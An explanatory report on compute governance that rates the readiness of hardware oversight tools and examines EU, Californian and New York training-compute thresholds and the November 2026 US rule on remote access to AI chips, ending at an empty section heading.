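# Readiness of compute governance technologies: what is in use, what is being piloted and what still needs research

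## What compute governance is and how readiness is judged

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the specialised chips it runs on and the data centres that house them. Governments already use some of its tools. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Other tools work only in a laboratory or exist only as designs. For some things a treaty might require, nobody has a method that a determined government could not get around.

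### Why oversight starts with chips

Compute means the processing power used to train or run AI systems. A model acquires its abilities during training, when software feeds it huge amounts of text or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code. One training run of a leading model takes far more compute than one answer, but a model in use produces a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from Nvidia and from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of the computing load.

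Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, while a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at full speed. Real runs fall well short of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the time available can calculate the maximum size of a training run.

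Data and ideas cannot be totalled in the same way, which is one of four reasons Sastry and colleagues give for governing AI through compute. The second is that large clusters are detectable. In 2024 they drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households, and sat in buildings that could cover several football fields. Third, access to compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Finally, few firms make the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML among the makers of production equipment. It also notes that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025 per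 cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them can leave nearly all other electronics alone.

Each of these advantages has limits. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding the building does not tell an inspector what its machines are computing. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. Training may also spread across many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, though nobody knows whether the method can keep up with frontier models. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying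 on finding secret data centres.

### Attestation and tamper evidence

Several of the tools depend on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip, which is linked to a public key. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware, its built-in control software, that carries the manufacturer's signature. It then records what it loaded and signs the record with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that nobody has altered the record since. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip in wide commercial use, already has these features. Scher and Thiergart point out that attestation depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine sign in the chip's place.

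Keeping the key secret depends on physically protecting the hardware, which can be tamper-evident or tamper-resistant. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that somebody interfered with it, as a broken seal does. It prevents nothing by itself, so it needs an inspector to check it and a penalty if the inspector finds tampering. Tamper-resistant hardware withstands interference up to a point. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-resistant if an attack would exceed the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all, and tamper-proof only if it defeats every attacker. Chip makers have less relevant experience than one might expect, because much of their security work protects users from outsiders, whereas here the possible attacker is the user, who has physical access to the chip.

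### Five levels of readiness

People call a tool "feasible" when a law requires it, when a demonstration has worked, or when an engineer can imagine building it. A five-level scale distinguishes these conditions.

| Level | Meaning | Nearest technology readiness level (TRL) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | A law or a supplier's contract requires the tool, and it operates | No equivalent |
| Pilot | It runs on real fleets or with real customers, by choice or on a limited scale | 7–9 |
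| Prototype | It has worked on real hardware in a test, but nobody uses it for oversight | 4–6 |
| Design | A description gives enough detail to build it with known engineering, but no working example exists | 2–3 |
| Open research problem | No known method meets the requirement against the stated adversary, however much engineering anyone pays for | 1, or none |

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a scale developed at NASA and now widely used by engineers. The scale runs from TRL 1, a basic principle, to TRL 9, a system proven in operation. TRLs correspond only loosely to the five levels, especially at the top and bottom. At the top, a tool can be legally in force even if its technical part would score poorly, because TRLs have no step for law. At the bottom, TRL 1 suggests that more work will advance the idea, but nobody knows whether that is true of an open research problem.

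The boundary between the last two levels matters most to anyone deciding what to fund. One test is whether engineers with unlimited money, staff and political will could list the parts they would build and explain why the result would withstand the stated adversary. If they could, the remaining work is engineering. If they would first have to find out whether any such method exists, it is science, and no amount of funding can guarantee a delivery date. A registry of who owns which AI chips is clearly an engineering task, since it needs software, staff and a law. A chip that blocks backpropagation, the training step that calculates how to adjust the weights, may still require science, because the operation is mathematically similar to others that the chip must allow. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work would take 2 to 15 years and add that it may be impossible.

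### Ready for which version, and against whom

Few tools have a single readiness level, partly because one name can cover several versions. Ansari gives two ratings to nine of the 20 mechanisms in the survey. For example, checking a chip's location with software and signal delays counts as near-term, while a hardware version with strong tamper resistance still needs research and development.

The adversary makes a bigger difference. A cooperative operator wants to comply and at worst makes mistakes. A commercial evader or smuggler cheats when cheating costs less than compliance. A state has its own laboratories and intelligence services, and it controls the local records. Ansari describes how the attacks change as resources grow. Companies would mostly attack the logic, by altering firmware or reshaping a job so that monitoring software misclassifies it. Better-funded groups can buy equipment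 to extract secrets from a chip's power draw, or to make a licence check fail with a precisely timed voltage pulse. States can open a chip and edit its circuits, though not thousands of chips one by one. Their more dangerous option is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would be present in a whole production run.

O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, classify attackers by how much they mind discovery as well as by their resources. Some spend little and greatly fear exposure, some spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and some do not care who finds out. This distinction matters for tamper evidence, which can deter a government that wants to remain in good standing under a treaty but does little against one that has decided to leave. Scher and Thiergart assume a government might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want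 mechanisms that make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. They think weaker measures could still help when inspectors combine several of them.

Compute reporting can be in force for firms while the means of checking a state's report remain, at best, designs with unsolved problems. If a cooperative firm reports that a training run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its report is enough, because the firm has logs and billing records and no wish to mislead. The main danger is an honest difference in how operations are counted. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. A common counting rule resolves this difference. But a rival government that submits the same figure under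 a treaty controls the data centres and the logs, and it can present one large run as many small ones. To believe the figure, an outsider would have to know how many chips the country has, what they all did, and that no further chips are running in an unlisted building.

### When the law runs ahead of the technique

The same example shows why legal adoption and technical maturity need separate marks. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order on AI (revoked in January 2025) and the United Kingdom's voluntary arrangements. All three relied on compute figures that developers supplied, and none had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. American export controls have a similar gap. They depend on knowing where a chip goes after its sale and who ends up using it, but provide no way to find out.

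Such laws are still useful. A reporting duty gives regulators information they would otherwise lack, and a company has something to lose if it is caught reporting a false figure. But "in force" then describes the legal duty and is little guide to the quality of the evidence behind the reports. A technology can also be available without a law that uses it. Nvidia built the H100's attestation features for the security of cloud customers, not for oversight. Ansari advises legislators to fund the research and hold off on mandates that assume it will succeed, since regulators lose credibility when nobody can enforce their rules.

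### What the published surveys found

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the most systematic attempt to classify the tools. It reviews the 2022–2026 literature on compute governance and the engineering literature on hardware security, and merges overlapping proposals into seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It then sorts these into four tiers by technology readiness level (TRL): "currently deployable" (7–9), "near-term" (4–6), "requires R&D" (2–3) and "speculative" (1). Each rating reflects the mechanism's most advanced publicly documented state, and where sources disagreed, Ansari followed the more cautious one. The "currently deployable" tier can include functional prototypes as well as systems in full production.

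Its main finding is that the mechanisms in the top tier mostly help a domestic regulator with legal authority over the firms concerned, while those that treaty verification would rely on still require R&D. These include meters inside chips, proofs of what a training run computed and off-switches in hardware. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, plus another 4 years before enough chips carry them. If work started in 2026, enough chips would therefore have them between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari guesses that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which gives governments the leverage to require such features, will erode sometime between 2032 and 2036. Both estimates are uncertain, but together they leave almost no room for delay.

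Scher and Thiergart wrote a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. The report is dated November 2024 and appeared as a preprint in June 2025. It rates the feasibility of each verification mechanism as high, medium or low and estimates the years needed to design and implement it. "High" means that "the world basically knows how to do this". "Medium" means that some innovation is missing, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. "Low" covers both very difficult technical projects and politically intractable ones, although the two call for different remedies. All the estimates assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under that assumption, Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verifiable even if the need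 came very soon, because physical access, such as inspectors counting chips, can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They say most of the mechanisms still need years of R&D.

| Mechanism | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of AI chips | Near-term | High, under 1 year |
| Location from signal delays, in software | Near-term | High, 2–4 years |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips, in data-centre equipment | Near-term | High, 1–2 years |
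| Similar limits built into the chips | Speculative | Medium, 3–5 years |
| Proof that a declared training record is genuine | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–3 years |
| FlexHEG, a secure processor enclosed with an AI chip | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the ratings measure different things. Ansari grades what exists today, while Scher and Thiergart grade the distance still to cover under very favourable conditions, so a "high" rating can accompany an estimated wait of four years. They do disagree about connection limits built into chips. Ansari stresses that no such chip exists and that training over slow connections is making the idea less useful. Scher and Thiergart share the second worry but still think that engineers could build one. Ansari's "speculative" rating seems to combine doubt about the tool's value with doubt about whether anyone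 can make it. Scher and Thiergart's rating of "medium, 1–3 years" for proof of training looks too confident. They concede that it may be impossible to know that a declared record is the only one that fits the evidence, which is a question for science by the test of unlimited money.

A third set of ratings covers FlexHEG alone. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) uses a colour code to rate the components of such a device from TRL 2 to TRL 6, and sets TRL 7 or above as the goal. It does not explain how the levels were assigned. The memo was also a call for funders and research teams, and it suggested that compelling prototypes could be ready by the end of 2025. Rating components is useful for planning research, but it can make the whole device look readier than it is. A device meant to withstand attack is no readier than its weakest part, and combining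 the parts takes further work.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. They distinguish between checking that a state's declared computing is what the state claims and checking that it has no undeclared computing. For both tasks, they expect that a state could probably circumvent verification devices in or around the chips until research has advanced considerably, although they outline a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

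None of these ratings is based on testing the mechanisms against an attacker. Ansari says that the tiers are one author's assessment of published work, with no formal poll of experts or independent readiness review, and that secret or proprietary projects may be further along. Scher and Thiergart call their estimates quick and preliminary and report low confidence in most of them. The two surveys broadly agree, but both rely on the same few technical papers, mainly those by Aarne, Petrie, Shavit and their colleagues, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between independent surveys would.

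## Reporting thresholds based on training compute

A compute threshold is a number of operations set in law. Developers who use more than that to train a model have extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Legislators chose compute partly because developers can estimate it before they train a model, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards.

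| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a rule of thumb | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
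| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports, mostly for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | California's definition | Disclosure filings, published risk documents, incident reports, mostly for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The European threshold

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. If such a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives this threshold.

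Under Article 52, the provider (usually the developer) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will pass it. The notice can be due before training starts, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Companies reserve chips for large runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training and notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the compute it uses for as long as it develops the model.

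A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark results, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU legislators postponed many of the Act's other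 duties in July 2026 but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The word "integer" makes it harder to avoid the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer", but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties fall on "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, says these companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic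 risk to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Developers in Europe report their compute figure to the regulator, while in California the figure only determines whether the law applies. California developers assess for themselves whether they have passed 10^26 operations, and the duties that follow concern risks and incidents. An early version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters gave up the audits, among other provisions, to address opposition.

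New York made a similar retreat. The RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, but legislators replaced this test with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. New York may yet require more than California does, because the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 includes the audits that California dropped, annually from 2028, but an audit of safety practices need not include a recount of the training compute.

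President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. It also covered large computing clusters, which Ansari describes as those exceeding 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. (Ansari names Executive Order 14179, but that order came three days later and dealt with the policies adopted under the revoked one.) In Ansari's view, the order showed that a government can administer compute reporting, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had reason to mislead.

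### Two ways to count

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods of estimating training compute. One starts from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 comes from the work per token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

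6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is well above the European threshold and about a third of California's. The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those P has to be the number in use.

The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = N × L × H × U

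N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation. It passes the European threshold on the third day and reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

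Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation because it depends on the software and on how often the run stalls. At 30 per cent instead of 40, the same cluster would need 39 days. A chip usually performs more operations per second when it uses shorter, less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation the same regardless of precision. The provider therefore has to use the peak speed for the precision in which it trained, which may not be the speed in the chip's headline specification.

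The two methods can also give different results because chips repeat some operations to save memory. The Commission lets providers leave these repeats out. Someone who counts chips and hours would have to subtract them, which requires knowing how the training software was set up.

Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement. That is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it makes the threshold less exact. A provider could estimate 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, report nothing and then use slightly more than 10^25. The Commission expects the provider to keep monitoring the run and to send a notification once it finds that it has crossed the threshold.

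### What belongs in the total

Both formulas suit a single long training run on a fixed body of text. Developers now do much work before and after that run, and someone has to decide which parts count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions, several of them large.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to count with the first formula. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the compute can go into producing attempts instead of adjusting parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts would use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 80% of the European threshold, before any training on them. The Commission's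 general rule appears to include these attempts, although providers may leave out the compute used to train the "reward models" that grade them. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications.

Synthetic data, which one model produces for training another, raises a similar question. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute for a failed data-generation experiment whose results it discards, or for synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The difference between discarded samples and a discarded experiment depends largely on what the provider says it was trying to do, so an outsider would need the provider's account even with a complete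 log of chip activity.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent", leaves a wider gap. The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with far less compute, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore stay below the threshold even if its parent took 10^26, provided that generating the parent's answers did not push the total over. Counting the parent's training in full would bring many small models under rules meant for the largest, but leaving it out means that a low compute figure is weak evidence of low ability.

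The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Because the test is relative, a company could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26, three times the European threshold, without counting as the provider of a new model. The Commission calls the test indicative and says that few modifications meet it today. This gap could become important as developers use more compute for training after the main run.

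### What compliance has shown so far

There is little public evidence. Developers notify the Commission, which must protect trade secrets, so outsiders cannot compare the reported figures with anything else. Public estimates of training compute are also lacking for the closed-weight models released in 2026. It is too early to learn much from enforcement because the Commission could not impose fines before August 2026.

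Outsiders can easily estimate a model's training compute when developers publish the inputs. In an annex to its guidelines, the Commission did this for eight unnamed models, most with between 600 million and 4 billion parameters. For six of them it multiplied parameters by tokens, and for two it used the chip-hours in the developer's documentation and assumed 50 per cent utilisation. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission used them to justify its lower threshold of 10^23. All of the estimates relied on developers' published figures, and all eight models were far smaller than those that raise the most concern.

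The two main thresholds now cover very different numbers of models. In October 2025, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) wrote that independent analysts believed only a small number of models had reached 10^26. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months. Providers also lack a formal technical standard to work from. The October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) says that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Providers therefore count compute according to non-binding guidelines, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

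### Whether the thresholds still select the right models

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways, which call for opposite corrections. First, leading developers keep using more compute, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models later covers ordinary ones. According to Ansari, the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. If that pace had continued from the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold, the largest training runs would have been about 32 times bigger by mid-2026. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

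Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take a tenth of that after a little over three years, and developers could reach it without crossing California's threshold. Raising the threshold would make this problem worse.

Which correction matters more depends on what the threshold is for. If the purpose is to find the most advanced models, gains in algorithmic efficiency have a limited effect, because the developers with the most compute can use the better algorithms too, and their largest runs will usually still produce the most capable models. But if the purpose is to catch every model that could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon, any fixed threshold will gradually become inadequate as such models take less compute to train. The AI Act mixes the two aims. It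 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says the level will move over time, but the compute threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it.

Training thresholds also exclude compute used after training. Many models now give better answers when they use more compute to work on a problem for longer. A user with enough chips could therefore get performance from a model below the threshold that would otherwise take a larger one, without changing the model's legal status. A regulator could allow for this by testing models with generous amounts of computing time, but only if it already knows about them.

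Splitting a training run across several sites does not change the total compute that counts towards the legal threshold. If three data centres each contribute 4 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, that model has been trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must notify the Commission. Splitting does make the run harder for others to notice, because each cloud company sees only its own third, which is below the threshold. Rules that apply to clusters are easier to avoid legally. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier calculation has a combined peak speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second, the figure in Biden's order, and two separate clusters of half the size would each have been well below it.

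Defenders reply that thresholds were only meant as a first filter. They see compute as an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely, and evaluations then establish what those models can do. I find no better filter in existing laws, and the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but keeps it as the most suitable one available.

 

Under the European law, a provider can contest the classification of a harmless model above the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. The Commission can do this only if it learns about the model in some way other than threshold reporting. California and New York instead add a revenue test, which spares small companies the heaviest duties. This doesn't help with capable models below the compute threshold, because a company has to meet both tests to count as a large developer. A start-up with billions in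 investment and little revenue could also train one of the biggest models in the world and still escape most of the duties.

The other common response is to revise thresholds periodically, but revision has so far been slow. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments, and the July amendments to the Act did not change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

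### Who checks the number

On the readiness scale, reporting based on training compute is in force for cooperative operators and, because of fines and whistleblowers, to some extent for commercial evaders. Independent checking of the reported number is not in force anywhere. The Commission can demand a provider's records, but the provider wrote them. It can also evaluate the model, but that would show what the model can do, not how many operations were used to train it.

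Cloud companies' billing data is the closest thing to an outside source. Ansari rates it as deployable today because these companies already record how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. That gives three of the four inputs to the hardware formula, since the chip's type determines its peak speed. The fourth, utilisation, would still have to come from the developer or from an assumption. The records also miss training in a developer's own data centres, and nobody routinely adds up one customer's use across several clouds. Counters inside the chips or rerunning sample calculations on trusted hardware might fill these gaps, but no regulator uses either.

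## Customer checks and licences for rented computing power

Since November 2026, American export law has relied on what cloud companies know about their customers. A customer that rents chips never takes possession of them, but for most purposes renting is as good as owning. The customer sends programs and data to a data centre over the internet and receives the results, which can include the weights of a newly trained model. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider identifies its customer and the customer's owners, let a government extend its rules on chip sales to rentals.

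### Why export controls left renting open

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, regulates shipments of goods, software and technology. In 2009 it advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. That advice still stood when the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022.

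A year later BIS extended the restrictions to chips exported to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and companies built data centres there to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips into China, but Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips when they could apparently rent time on them lawfully.

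In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that American compute providers identify their customers much as banks do, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They argued that renting out computing power allows finer control than selling hardware, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and colleagues, developed the idea and proposed a wider role for cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers of AI rules. In January 2024 BIS proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office.

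Congress then considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud access to chips. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. It has not become law, and BIS went ahead without it.

### Who needs a licence

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies remote access to "a significant volume of computing power". These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in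 Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under an American arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22.

If an overseas data centre begins to serve such companies above the limit after the chips are sold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. The rule also covers chips installed in foreign-made servers. But because it applies to exports and transfers abroad, it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have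 required an identity check for such rentals.

One exemption, based on purpose, lets data centres provide computing power without a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and a tool that generates new content does not qualify.

BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a high risk of diversion. Such a requirement already applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Recipients in the five new countries are exempt if their headquarters or ultimate parent is American and the exporter files monthly reports. These reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the product,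 its computing power, the quantity and the destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They give BIS a partial register of chips in those countries, though only at the time of delivery.

Law firms disagree about the list of countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, whereas the rule's summary names only the five. Another provision may cover the Emirates, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also restores older licence requirements for three whole groups of countries. Hawkins's *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (2026) reported that the US government had separately eased controls for the Emirates in July.

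### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit is 12 million in "aggregate total processing performance". Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's power, its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit therefore corresponds to

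12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

With a newer chip of twice the power, it would be about 380.

Dividing the limit by 16 gives the combined peak speed of those chips in 16-bit arithmetic, 750,000 trillion or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation they would perform 3 × 10^17. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they would need

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

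or about 386 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, where an H100 is twice as fast, could halve that. California's threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten years at the slower speed.

The limit is therefore a strict barrier to frontier training. A developer competing with the leading companies needs far more than 760 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 would be about 130 times the limit. The rule also covers much activity unrelated to frontier training. A Chinese carmaker or games company could exceed the limit just by running chatbots for its customers abroad. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded. That rule would have let exporters send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to Mondaq's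 *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The two figures are not quite comparable, because the old one limited yearly deliveries and the new one limits the capacity that restricted companies can use at a data centre.

The new limit is looser in one respect, because it applies to computing speed rather than total computation. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilisation, which is well over the European threshold. Yet the data centre would stay below 12 million TPP the whole time if it had no other customers of this kind.

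On WilmerHale's reading, BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies have at one site, so ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would exceed the limit. BIS also adds up "linked data centres", separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the limit by putting 700 chips in each of several buildings and joining them with fast cables. The industry is moving towards connected sites anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google intends to run a whole campus of computing facilities as a single system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect clusters in different regions. Operators with several sites now have to work out which ones count as linked, and Morrison Foerster advises them to consider separating the chips that serve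 restricted customers from the rest.

A small data centre can also need a licence below the limit of 12 million TPP. In BIS's view, the older restriction on chips "for an entity" already applies if a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's total compute. A Chinese customer using 350 of a site's 600 H100s, for example, is using less than half of 12 million TPP but more than half of the site's compute.

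### Checking customers and their owners

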